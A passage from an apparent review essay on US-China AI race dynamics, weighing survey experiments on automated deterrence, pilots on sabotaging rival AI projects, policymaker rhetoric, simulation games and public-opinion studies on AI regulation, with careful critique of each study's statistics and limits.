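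The public's estimates support the theory. People with no training in strategy apparently saw that a threat is more believable when nobody can decide against carrying it out. Yet in the two versions of the 2023 survey, between 42 and 47 percent of respondents supported crossing the line despite an explicit threat of nuclear attack on their own country. Some probably thought Russia was bluffing, and others may have put great weight on the promise to defend Estonia.

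The MPs' answers fit the theory less well. Automation made them more willing to back down, but it did not make them think the threat was more likely to be carried out, which in the theory is the reason for backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. But if an MP only weighs outcomes by their probability, a confident guess of 39 percent and a shaky guess of 39 percent lead to the same decision. The explanation works only if MPs also dislike not knowing the odds, a common attitude that isn't part of the simple deterrence model.

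They also suggest, plausibly, that MPs thought it would be easier to justify backing down to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine. The experiment didn't test either explanation, and chance could also have contributed, since a nine-point change among 117 MPs amounts to about ten or eleven people.

An MP who put the chance of a nuclear strike at 39 percent and still wanted to cross the line was acting as if abandoning Estonia would be at least 39 percent as bad as a nuclear strike, assuming that backing down would have removed the danger. The estimate was not outlandish, since American intelligence agencies once thought the chance of Russian nuclear use could be as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

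The result is also harder to interpret because the public believes automation makes accidents more likely. Someone might back down because the threat is more credible or because a malfunction could start a war anyway. Respondents could also have inferred that a president who hands nuclear weapons to a computer is unusually reckless. They would then have believed the threat because of his recklessness, and removing human control would matter only as evidence of it.

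If these findings carry over to AI, a state could make a threat of sabotage more believable by automating it, for example with a cyberattack that starts when a rival's data center passes some limit. The system would need a reliable way to detect that the rival had passed the limit, and Arnold thinks states lack one. In Delaney's last step, the United States backs down. He argues that American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage over China. He may be right, but many Britons in the 2023 study were willing to risk a nuclear attack to defend a small ally.

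### Deciding on a first strike

Schwartz and Horowitz asked people how to respond to a threat. MAIM also requires a state to be willing to carry out a threat, and the only direct evidence about that willingness comes from very small, informal pilots.

One is the pilot mentioned earlier, whose 42 participants came from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common topic. About half of them imagined being president of the United States. In their scenario, China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, and China intends to give it control of the country's systems, including its military, within days or weeks. No more intelligence will arrive in time. The president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate military strike "using all available capabilities." Thirty-eight percent of this group authorized the strike.

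That is roughly eight people out of 21. In a random sample of that size, the result would be compatible with about 20 to 60 percent of the population authorizing the strike. This sample was not random, so even that range cannot be applied to the general public. The participants had probably thought about self-improving AI far more than most voters have.

All 42 participants also estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China within 100 years. Those who had read the crisis scenario responded to it before giving these estimates.

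| | No scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI labs and data centers | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moves to a joint international project | 13% | 20% |

The group that read about the crisis gave higher estimates on all four questions. A combined test had a p-value of 0.04, which suggests that chance alone would seldom produce such a result. But the same people answered every question, and someone optimistic about one kind of cooperation is likely to be optimistic about the others. If the test treated the answers as independent, it made the evidence look stronger than it was.

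Two later pilots, with 39 and 40 US participants, did not find a similar effect on attitudes to cooperation. Only one included the strike. The other asked people whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, and kept questioning them until most concluded they would trust nobody.

In the pilot with the strike, 90 percent of conservatives and 20 percent of liberals authorized it. If half of the 40 participants read the scenario and they were evenly divided by ideology, that is nine conservatives and two liberals. A gap that wide would be unlikely to arise by chance even in groups of ten, but the true difference could be much smaller.

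Conservatives and liberals in this pilot favored cooperation to a similar degree. Across the two pilots, support for a joint international project over a competitive race averaged between 5.6 and 6.1 on a seven-point scale. Hendrycks and Khoja also combine willingness to attack with support for cooperation, because they think threats can lead to enforceable agreements. The conservatives may have reasoned the same way, or they may have endorsed a joint project because it sounds nice. Agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI averaged above 6, but one commenter pointed out that people would probably say the same about sole control of almost anything.

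The scenario is also a poor test of MAIM. It starts after deterrence has failed and offers an all-out strike, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states begin with milder sabotage. Someone who refused the strike might have approved a cyberattack. The scenario also leaves out China's nuclear weapons, so some of those who approved might have changed their minds if an adviser had mentioned retaliation.

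No large survey appears to have covered public views on sabotaging a rival's AI project. Larger surveys on military AI are about weapons. Gallup found that 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that opinions changed if people believed another country was working on them.

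A more useful vignette would put participants in charge of the threatened project. Some would read that sabotage would destroy only the project, and others would read that it would also lead to a wider conflict. If Rehman and colleagues are right, the first group should be much more willing to keep building.

### From a scenario to a crisis

People may not do in a crisis what they say they would do in a survey. A respondent who authorizes a strike risks nothing. Respondents also get information that a president might not have. In the Estonia experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz said that intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin gave the order, so that respondents would take both threats seriously. Real agencies might disagree, and a leader could use the doubt as a reason to wait. Leaders can also negotiate, stall or try something smaller, while respondents have to answer the question they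 are given.

The difference in support between two versions of a scenario is therefore easier to trust than the level of support in either. If people exaggerate their courage by the same amount in both versions, the exaggeration cancels out in the difference. The exaggeration would not cancel out if automation frightens people more in real life than on paper.

Researchers have few real crises to check their results against. Only one direct conflict between nuclear powers, the Kargil War of 1999, has been large enough to meet a standard definition of war. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept this, but India did not. Neither side had an automated launch system.

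People under pressure can also refuse to do what the plan requires. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a computer error and did not pass the warning to his superiors. If someone had asked him a year earlier whether he would report such a warning, he might well have said yes.

The public opinion that surveys measure can influence leaders in a crisis, even if it doesn't predict what they would do on their own. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use military force when the public favored it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters.

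## How policymakers reason about the race

Presidents and ministers rarely answer surveys about AI, so most evidence about how policymakers see the race is indirect. Researchers have surveyed local officials, but these officials have no say over policy toward China. National leaders publish plans and give speeches, but they may do so to win votes or funding rather than to explain what they believe. In simulation games, people act out leaders' choices over several hours, but most players have never held office.

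### What local officials expect

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The table shows the percentage who agreed that the government should regulate AI.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56 | 74 |
| Democrats | 75 | 84 |
| Republicans | 43 | 68 |

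The two samples contained different people, so the results can't show that any individual official changed their mind. A change in the party mix doesn't explain the rise in support, because the share of Republicans, who favor regulation less, grew from 55 percent in the first sample to 59 percent in the second. Support grew more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant.

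Officials also became more pessimistic about the overall effect AI will have by 2100. Between 2022 and 2023, the share expecting a positive effect fell from 37 to 22 percent, while the share expecting a negative effect rose from 35 to 55 percent. Answers to the narrower questions, about topics such as jobs, surveillance and war, showed no statistically significant change. ChatGPT may have changed officials' general feeling about AI more than their expectations of what it will do. The survey could also have missed modest changes, because each official answered only some of the narrower questions.

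Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, but Democrats were more supportive of almost every policy proposal, from safety rules for AI systems to a universal basic income. Two officials can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still want different laws because they disagree about the role of government.

The question closest to the AI race was whether AI would make a war between great powers more likely between 2025 and 2050. Across the two surveys, 56 percent of the officials said it would and 24 percent said they didn't know. These answers don't show what the officials want the United States to do, since those who think AI makes war more likely might favor either negotiating with China or arming more heavily in case of war.

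Just over half of the officials said they didn't know enough to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Hatz and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to state or federal policymakers. They knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI, and that one was also of local officials. The experiment on British Members of Parliament involved national legislators, but it concerned a nuclear threat.

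### What state committees write about

Many state governments have set up committees to study AI. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) scored reports from 18 of these committees on how fully they discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health and education. For government services, the reports received 83 percent of the possible points for discussing benefits and 58 percent for discussing risks. No report mentioned any risk for agriculture.

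None of the 18 reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, and only 13 percent mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. In a collection of research on AI risk, the figures were 48 and 57 percent. The comparison is uneven, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge, because they picked that collection for its focus on risk, while many of the committees were looking for ways to use AI in state agencies. Nearly all the reports also date from 2023 to 2025, so a committee writing today might have different worries.

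The states in these reports compete mostly for business. Eleven of the 18 committees gave economic growth as a reason for their work. Arkansas wanted to stay "at the forefront of AI innovation," and California wanted companies to locate and hire there. A state that uses AI to shorten the line at a licensing office benefits whether or not its neighbor does the same. The committees were therefore weighing benefits against drawbacks and had little need to estimate what a rival would do. The reports don't mention superintelligence, but this doesn't show that the members had considered the danger and dismissed it.

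### How the race story spread in Washington

National officials do write about a rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used these fears to argue against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Defense companies used the same fears to argue for more military spending on AI.

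In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022. After the release of ChatGPT, three ideas became popular in policy circles: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance.

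In the two-state model, lasting dominance makes *W* and *L* very large, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma unless *p* is high. The model leaves out the effect of the export controls, which may make a country without enough chips hold back even if it would rather race. An official who supports the controls is trying to force *b* up without having to trust China.

The Trump administration kept the idea of a race but changed what counts as winning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI," and proposes to win by removing regulations, building infrastructure quickly and exporting American technology. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said winning means the world runs on American technology rather than China's. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

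Officials who agreed that there was a race with China could support nearly opposite policies on chip sales, depending on how they defined winning. Selling advanced chips to China helps China win if the goal is to build AGI first, but it can help the United States win if the goal is market share. David Sacks, for example, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

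Neither the plan's opening line nor David Sacks's definition of winning includes a chance of catastrophe. If *p* is zero and *L* = *W*, two racing states in the two-state model get 0 each, the same as if neither built, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. If AI also makes both countries richer, both are better off racing than holding back. Game theorists call this deadlock. An official who sees the race this way can reject a pause without distrusting China, because a pause would only delay the benefits.

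Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard." That implies a large *L*, which raises the trust that restraint requires but doesn't rule out an agreement. His statement is compatible with another report that Transformer cites, which said the two governments were considering official talks on AI, led by Bessent.

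### What Chinese sources say

Chinese plans show less of a sprint toward superintelligence than American rhetoric suggests. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed whole economies without giving one country permanent control of the world.

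A government with a secret AGI project would leave it out of its published plans. China's computing power is better evidence because large data centers are hard to hide. Transformer reports no concerted effort by the Chinese government to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a large state-led AGI project would require. Private companies could still build AGI without such a project, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to. But Chinese companies have invested far less than American ones.

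Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the language of a race makes both China and the United States less safe. It rewards speed, discourages them from sharing information about dangers, and leads each to interpret the other's precautions as hostile. This is a version of the security dilemma. Xiao also describes a danger specific to AI, that one side may mistake a malfunction for an attack. If a Chinese AI system accidentally disrupted an American power grid, American officials might have very little time to work out whether it was deliberate.

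Xiao recommends small steps, such as exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Kydd's theory of reassurance implies that steps this small would do little to build trust. But even governments that distrust each other can use a hotline to find out whether an incident, such as a power cut, was an accident.

Xiao is an expert at a Chinese university and doesn't speak for the Chinese government, and the essay doesn't say what China would do if the United States stopped. The table places Xiao's position beside the others. The games are inferred from what each person or group wrote or said, since none of them set out a formal model.

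| Source | What success means | Game it suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington policy circles after ChatGPT | Building AGI first and keeping lasting dominance | Prisoner's dilemma, unless *p* is high | How high *p* would have to be to justify stopping |
| David Sacks | The world runs on American technology | Deadlock | Catastrophe |
| Scott Bessent | The United States sets the standard | Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma, depending on *p* | How likely China is to hold back |
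| China's AI+ Initiative | AI spreads through the economy | None | AGI and superintelligence |
| Xiao | The two countries manage shared risks while still competing | Stag hunt | Numbers for *p* and *W* |
| State committees | Growth and better public services | None | A rival's choices |

### Whether the story is dangerous

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who wrote about AI race rhetoric with Stephen Cave in 2018, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction." He thinks it misrepresents what China is doing but could come true because people believe it. If American leaders keep saying they are racing for dominance, Chinese leaders have reason to race too.

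His argument works if the two countries are in a stag hunt, such as the one in which each should hold back if it is at least 44 percent confident that the other will. If Chinese officials think there is a 50 percent chance that the United States will hold back, they hold back too. If an American speech describing a race lowers their estimate to 40 percent, they build, which starts the race.

The same tough speech would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, and it could even keep China out of the race in a game of chicken. People who disagree about whether tough talk prevents or causes a race may therefore disagree more about the payoffs than about how China interprets such talk.

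There is little direct evidence that American rhetoric affects China. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said its first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is the effect Ó hÉigeartaigh fears, but it is one person's account.

Transformer also shows that claims of a race have benefited the people who make them. Citing the New Yorker, it reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. China may still be racing, since a company can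 also profit from a true warning. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor, which gives both the author and the editor a stake in the argument.

People who think the rivalry is real can point to China's stated goal of leading the world by 2030 and to the ambitions of its companies. Even Xiao does not ask either country to give up competing. The Chinese documents also describe what China wants at a time when superintelligence seems far away, and China could change its plans if it came to believe that the United States was close to a decisive lead. An American who accepts everything in the documents might therefore still put *b* well below 100 percent.

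The United States and China can also be in more than one contest. They clearly compete over chips, markets and military technology, but that doesn't establish that both are trying to build superintelligence, a claim Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects. Much of the dispute comes from using evidence of the first kind of competition to settle whether there is a race to superintelligence.

### Playing out an AI race

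A simulation game can show how people respond to a rival over time, which a speech cannot. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and research projects, which they can keep secret, and a facilitator decides what happens. The most advanced technology in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team builds it, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe.

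*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The company teams generally raced each other, and often neglected safety in their own research while telling governments it was important. Most teams used underhanded tactics in secret while condemning them in public. Races often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Katzke and Futerman predicted such attacks in *The Manhattan Trap*.

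Governments often tried to negotiate near the end of the game, when they had little time. These talks usually failed, and players often broke the agreements they did reach. The best results came when players recognized the danger early, built trust over years of game time, and signed agreements with strong verification. Even then, humanity's survival typically depended partly on dice rolls.

The groups listed as players include AI companies, insurers, think tanks, students and academics, but no government body. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone working in or training for AI development or governance. The games therefore mostly show how people who know the field expect leaders to behave.

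The facilitators found that the team playing China was generally more consistent and rational about reducing risk than the team playing the United States, partly because American elections disrupted long-term plans. The games took place in Europe, the United States, Singapore and online, so the China team's choices are better evidence of what such players believe about China than of what China would do.

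Some of the patterns also follow from the game's rules. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they limited each team to two policy actions per turn, so it is unsurprising that governments usually reacted too late. The deception may be more informative, because the rules allowed secret actions but didn't require anyone to lie.

The same three people helped design the game, ran it, decided the results of players' actions, and later picked out the patterns. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence from the other games depends on memory. They also didn't compare games with different rules, so the patterns can't show what caused a race or what would have prevented one.

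Facilitating the games made Gruetzemacher and colleagues more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that protected the independence of Western states. In the two-state model, such an agreement lowers *L*. In the stag hunt with a 44 percent threshold, an agreement that made losing harmless would lower the threshold to 29 percent. Negotiators who cannot agree to stop the race might therefore still make restraint easier by agreeing on how the winner will treat the loser.

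### Security professionals in a crisis

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran a more controlled exercise in 2023. In the exercise, described in *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience played the government of Green State, a fictional nuclear power. Its rival, Purple State, also had nuclear weapons and was threatening one of Green's allies. The researchers invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of China or Russia.

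The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its military and decision-making. The other knew that Purple used AI but not how. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which they had scripted to become more aggressive in each of three rounds. Purple first pressured Green's ally, then struck some of its bases, then launched large conventional attacks on both countries.

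| Players' decision or estimate | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of responding to the first crisis | Mostly a mix, such as diplomacy and military moves | Mostly a mix | No |
| Strength of the first response | More mild signals | More medium-strength signals | No |
| Main target after the limited strikes | Purple's decision-making systems | Purple's weapons | No |
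| Estimated risk of nuclear escalation | Similar | Similar | No |
| Response to the large attacks | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional strikes | Yes |

The players who didn't know what Purple's AI could do explained their stronger response as "escalating to de-escalate," which means hitting hard enough to make the other side stop. They also hoped that force would make up for their lack of intelligence on Purple. In the first round, the same uncertainty had led them to try more diplomacy, so it may have made them more aggressive only once they believed they were at war.

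This appears to conflict with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams often take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, but the decisions are different. A company that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to skip safety tests, while a general who doesn't know how an enemy's computers will interpret an attack may be tempted to find out by attacking.

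The result is weak evidence for either idea. Only one of at least five comparisons was significant, and with that many tests, one could easily be significant by chance. Players also discussed the crisis in groups, so the 29 players' answers were not independent, and one persuasive general could have moved a whole group toward stronger strikes.

The nonsignificant results are just as uncertain. CSIS concludes from them that AI "does not pose risks on its own," but a game with 29 players could miss a substantial effect. In the first round, for example, 36 percent of responses were of medium strength when players knew about Purple's AI, compared with 60 percent when they did not. The researchers call for larger studies with more players from outside the United States. They also suggest comparing experts with the general public, which this exercise could not do because all its players were professionals.

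The game was also about AI as a tool in a conventional crisis, so nobody had to decide whether to build superintelligence. No player controlled Purple, so the researchers couldn't see whether two real teams would have calmed each other down.

### Whether officials think differently from the public

Officials might reason about rivals differently from laypeople because they have more experience or more power. In *The Damocles Delusion*, the political scientist Caleb Pomeroy argues that a sense of power makes other countries seem more threatening because people who feel powerful rely more on gut instinct and their existing beliefs.

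He asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbor would have a nuclear bomb within six months. All read that the neighbor had a 10 percent chance of eventually using its weapons against them. Some read that their country was much stronger and that a strike on the neighbor's nuclear sites would have a 90 percent chance of success. Others read that the two countries were about equally strong and that a strike would have a 10 percent chance of success.

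People leading the stronger country rated the neighbor about a quarter of a point more threatening on a scale from 0 to 10, and they were more willing to attack. The threat ratings are better evidence that they were following their instincts, because the stated danger was the same for everyone and the stronger country had more ways to deal with it. Their willingness to attack could also reflect careful planning, since a strike is more attractive when it will probably work. An experiment with 1,434 American adults produced similar results.

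Pomeroy also reanalyzed a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, including officials, military officers, legislators, journalists and business people. Those who thought Russian power had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO expansion and Ukraine as threats. This fits the experiments, but a survey can't show that feeling powerful made them feel threatened. People who trust Russian state television, for example, might have gotten both beliefs from it.

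American leaders have also felt strong and threatened at the same time. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1970, President Nixon called the United States "the first nation in the world in strength," while a senior defense official listed the ways that new Soviet weapons endangered American cities, airfields and missiles. If the same is true of AI, then as their lead grows, American officials could want more assurance from China before holding back. However, none of these studies covered AI, and the laboratory race showed no reliable sign that being ahead makes people take more risks.

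The effect was much the same among elites and the public. Pomeroy links this to other research that finds striking similarities between the two groups, citing Joshua Kertzer's 2022 reassessment of the supposed gaps between them. On this view, experiments on ordinary people can help us understand how officials respond to a change in their situation. They are less useful for predicting what officials think on average, because two groups can react to news in the same way but start from different opinions.

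Those starting opinions may differ because of who becomes an official. In the surveys by Hatz and colleagues, 72 percent of the local officials who gave their gender were men, and about 70 percent of those who gave their age were born in 1965 or earlier. Older Americans care much more than younger ones about leading the world in AI. If town council members cared more than residents about winning the race, their age might explain the gap. A fair comparison would match each official with a voter of the same age, sex, education and party.

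Officials may reason as voters do, but they also stand to gain from what they say in ways that voters don't. Samm Sacks described it as an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything will get it done. A legislator who wants money for a new laboratory may talk about beating China even if she thinks a catastrophe is the greater danger.

A survey could distinguish between these explanations by asking voters and congressional staff what the United States should do if China stopped building superintelligence, and what it should do if China continued. The staff would need to answer anonymously, since their employers could lose votes over an answer that sounded soft on China.

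## What changes support for AI policy

A voter who comes to believe that superintelligence is dangerous will support a law against it only if she also thinks that the law would reduce the danger, that somebody could enforce it, and that it wouldn't hand the race to China. In the two-state model, a voter who thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and who gives China a 30 percent chance of holding back, should favor restraint only if she puts *p* above about 27 percent. News that raised her estimate of *p* from 10 to 20 percent would worry her more but shouldn't change which policy she favors.

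Most researchers have asked people about risk and policy in the same survey. These surveys show which views people tend to hold together, but only an experiment can show whether changing one view changes another.

### Who supports restrictions

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analyzed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Some statements were about slowing AI down through regulation and public campaigns, and others were about banning smarter-than-human AI, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Average support was 4.8 for slowing down and 4.7 for the bans, a little above the neutral answer of 4.

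Perceived risk was the best predictor of support for both slowing down and the bans. Among people with similar backgrounds and levels of trust, those who scored about 1.6 points higher on perceived risk scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing down and almost one point higher on support for the bans.

However, the risk score is a poor measure of *p*. It averages agreement with four statements, only one of which is about extinction. The others are about harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations. Respondents agreed least with the statement on extinction (3.9) and most with the one on future generations (5.1), so someone who worries only about scams and lost jobs could get a high score.

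It is also unclear what causes what. Fear of AI may lead people to support a ban, but people who already want a ban have a reason to call AI harmful, and people who simply dislike AI may agree with any statement against it.

Bullock and colleagues also report that people who trust the government more are more supportive of both kinds of policy, but only after adjusting for trust in AI companies and in AI itself. Without that adjustment, the government score has almost no correlation with support for either policy. Only one of the score's three questions was directly about trust in governments, and it correlates negatively with support, apparently because people who trust governments also tend to trust companies and AI. The other two were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. People may therefore favor rules more when they think a government could enforce them, whether or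 not they trust it in general.

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 adults in seven countries whether AI requires regulation (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Average agreement ranged from 4.8 out of 7 in India to 5.6 in China, and was 5.4 in the United States. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a risk, and among those who were older, richer, better educated, or able to answer three factual questions about AI. Confidence in government had no significant association with support, perhaps because the confidence question was about government in general, not its power over AI.

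In the 2023 American data, people who came across AI more often were less supportive of slowing it down. This is consistent with the finding about knowledge, because someone who knows AI well can want rules for it without wanting to slow it down.

The evidence on political views is mixed. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between left-right views and support for regulation, while American conservatives in 2023 were slightly more supportive of bans than liberals. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) report in *Understanding support for AI regulation* that, among 1,506 people in Germany surveyed by telephone in June 2023, support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The German respondents had a specific proposal to judge, which may have made party loyalties more important.

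### Testing the parts of a policy separately

The forced-choice polls described earlier put several things into each option, so it is hard to know which of them people were choosing. A conjoint experiment varies each feature of a policy at random to separate their effects. Lundgren and Tallberg used three features, and they give this example of a pair that respondents might see:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
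|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it applies | National level | International level |

Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. For each pair, she chose one proposal and rated both. A single choice can't show whether she wanted safety, government authority or a national rule, since the proposal she chose may have offered all three. But the features varied at random from pair to pair. Across all 256,302 proposals, those that promoted safety came from governments about as often as from firms, and were national about as often as international. The effects of the other features therefore cancel out, so if people still choose safety proposals more often, safety must be the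 reason.

When people chose between two AI policy proposals, they picked about 56 percent of the safety proposals and 44 percent of the innovation proposals. Both proposals in a pair often had the same purpose, which narrowed the gap to 12 percentage points. When the purposes differed, people chose the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about three percentage points each.

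None of these preferences is overwhelming. Being first in the pair helped a proposal nearly as much as promoting safety did. This suggests that many respondents had no strong view, though it doesn't bias the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions.

The table shows which option people preferred in each country.

| | Purpose | Who develops it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
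| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Safety, not quite significant | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

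The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. The Indian results are less precise because the sample included few people with little education, and some respondents count up to 17 times as much as the average person after weighting.

Highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favored safety less strongly than everyone else, and favored government authority more strongly. If policymakers resemble this group, they may care somewhat less about safety than the public does.

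None of the features mentioned a rival, a treaty or inspections. Choosing safety meant giving up a proposal to promote innovation, but respondents were not told that their country might fall behind another.

The feature of the experiment closest to an international agreement was whether the rules were national or international. Only in the United States and China did people not prefer international rules, which Lundgren and Tallberg link to the two countries' dominant position in AI. People in a leading country may fear that such rules would make it lose its lead, while people elsewhere may see them as their only way to influence American and Chinese companies. Americans might also reject international rules if they expected China to break them, but the experiment did not measure what respondents expected of other countries. Across all seven countries, the preference for international rules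 was strongest for warfare.

Few, if any, conjoint experiments on an AI treaty have varied whether China signs, how reliably inspectors would detect cheating, and what would happen to a country that cheated. Such an experiment would show how much support increases with better verification, and so whether people need the kind of assurance about a rival that *b* represents in the race models.

### What people read and hear

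In May 2024, researchers gave some Americans a mock news article about AI's benefits and others an article of similar length about its risks. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. A control group read only a short definition of AI. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales, and the analysis included about 3,000 people.

The article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.8 points but raised support for federal regulation by only 0.2. The article about benefits raised expectations by 0.4 points and had no significant effect on support for regulation. People's beliefs about AI changed much more than their views on policy. Many respondents may already have supported regulation, leaving little room for an increase. Others may have become more worried without thinking the federal government could do much about it.

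The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so this rule could not remove its hasty respondents. This could explain part of the difference between the control group and the two article groups. The difference between the two article groups is more reliable because the rule applied to both. After reading, their expectations differed by 1.2 points.

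Positive messages about AI may weaken support for regulation on some topics. In a separate online experiment about AI's effects on the environment, positive messages lowered support for regulation and negative ones raised it. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the messages made little difference.

Very short messages seem to have less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested single-sentence messages, some with pictures. Without a message, 58 percent of respondents supported developing AI, compared with 59 percent after a hopeful sentence and 55 percent after one that listed dangers, including the end of humanity.

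The subject of a message may matter as well as its length. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 respondents in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. Messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

An audience that hears the case for existential risk at length may respond differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match before-and-after answers from 89 of them.

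Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. This question comes closer to measuring *p* than most poll questions because it is conditional on development going ahead. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, but the change depended on how much people already knew about the subject.

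| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These people had chosen to attend an event about AI killing everyone and were already unusually worried. Before the event, their median estimate of that risk was about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers asked a similar question in a 2023 survey.

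The study had no control group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. Some people may have raised their estimates because they thought the organizers wanted them to. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. The larger changes among newcomers are what one would expect if the arguments persuaded people, but newcomers may also be quicker to defer to a speaker.

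Even if the whole increase was real, it would change few choices in the two-state model. With the same payoffs as before, moving from 50.5 to 56.9 percent lowers the confidence in China needed for restraint from about 11 percent to about 8 percent. The same 6.4-point increase would matter more to the voter described above if she started at 25 percent, because it would take her past her threshold of 27 percent.

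The survey asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and agreement rose from 93 to 96 percent. It did not ask about a specific policy, and someone could agree with that statement and still want the United States to build superintelligence first.

### What news about a rival does

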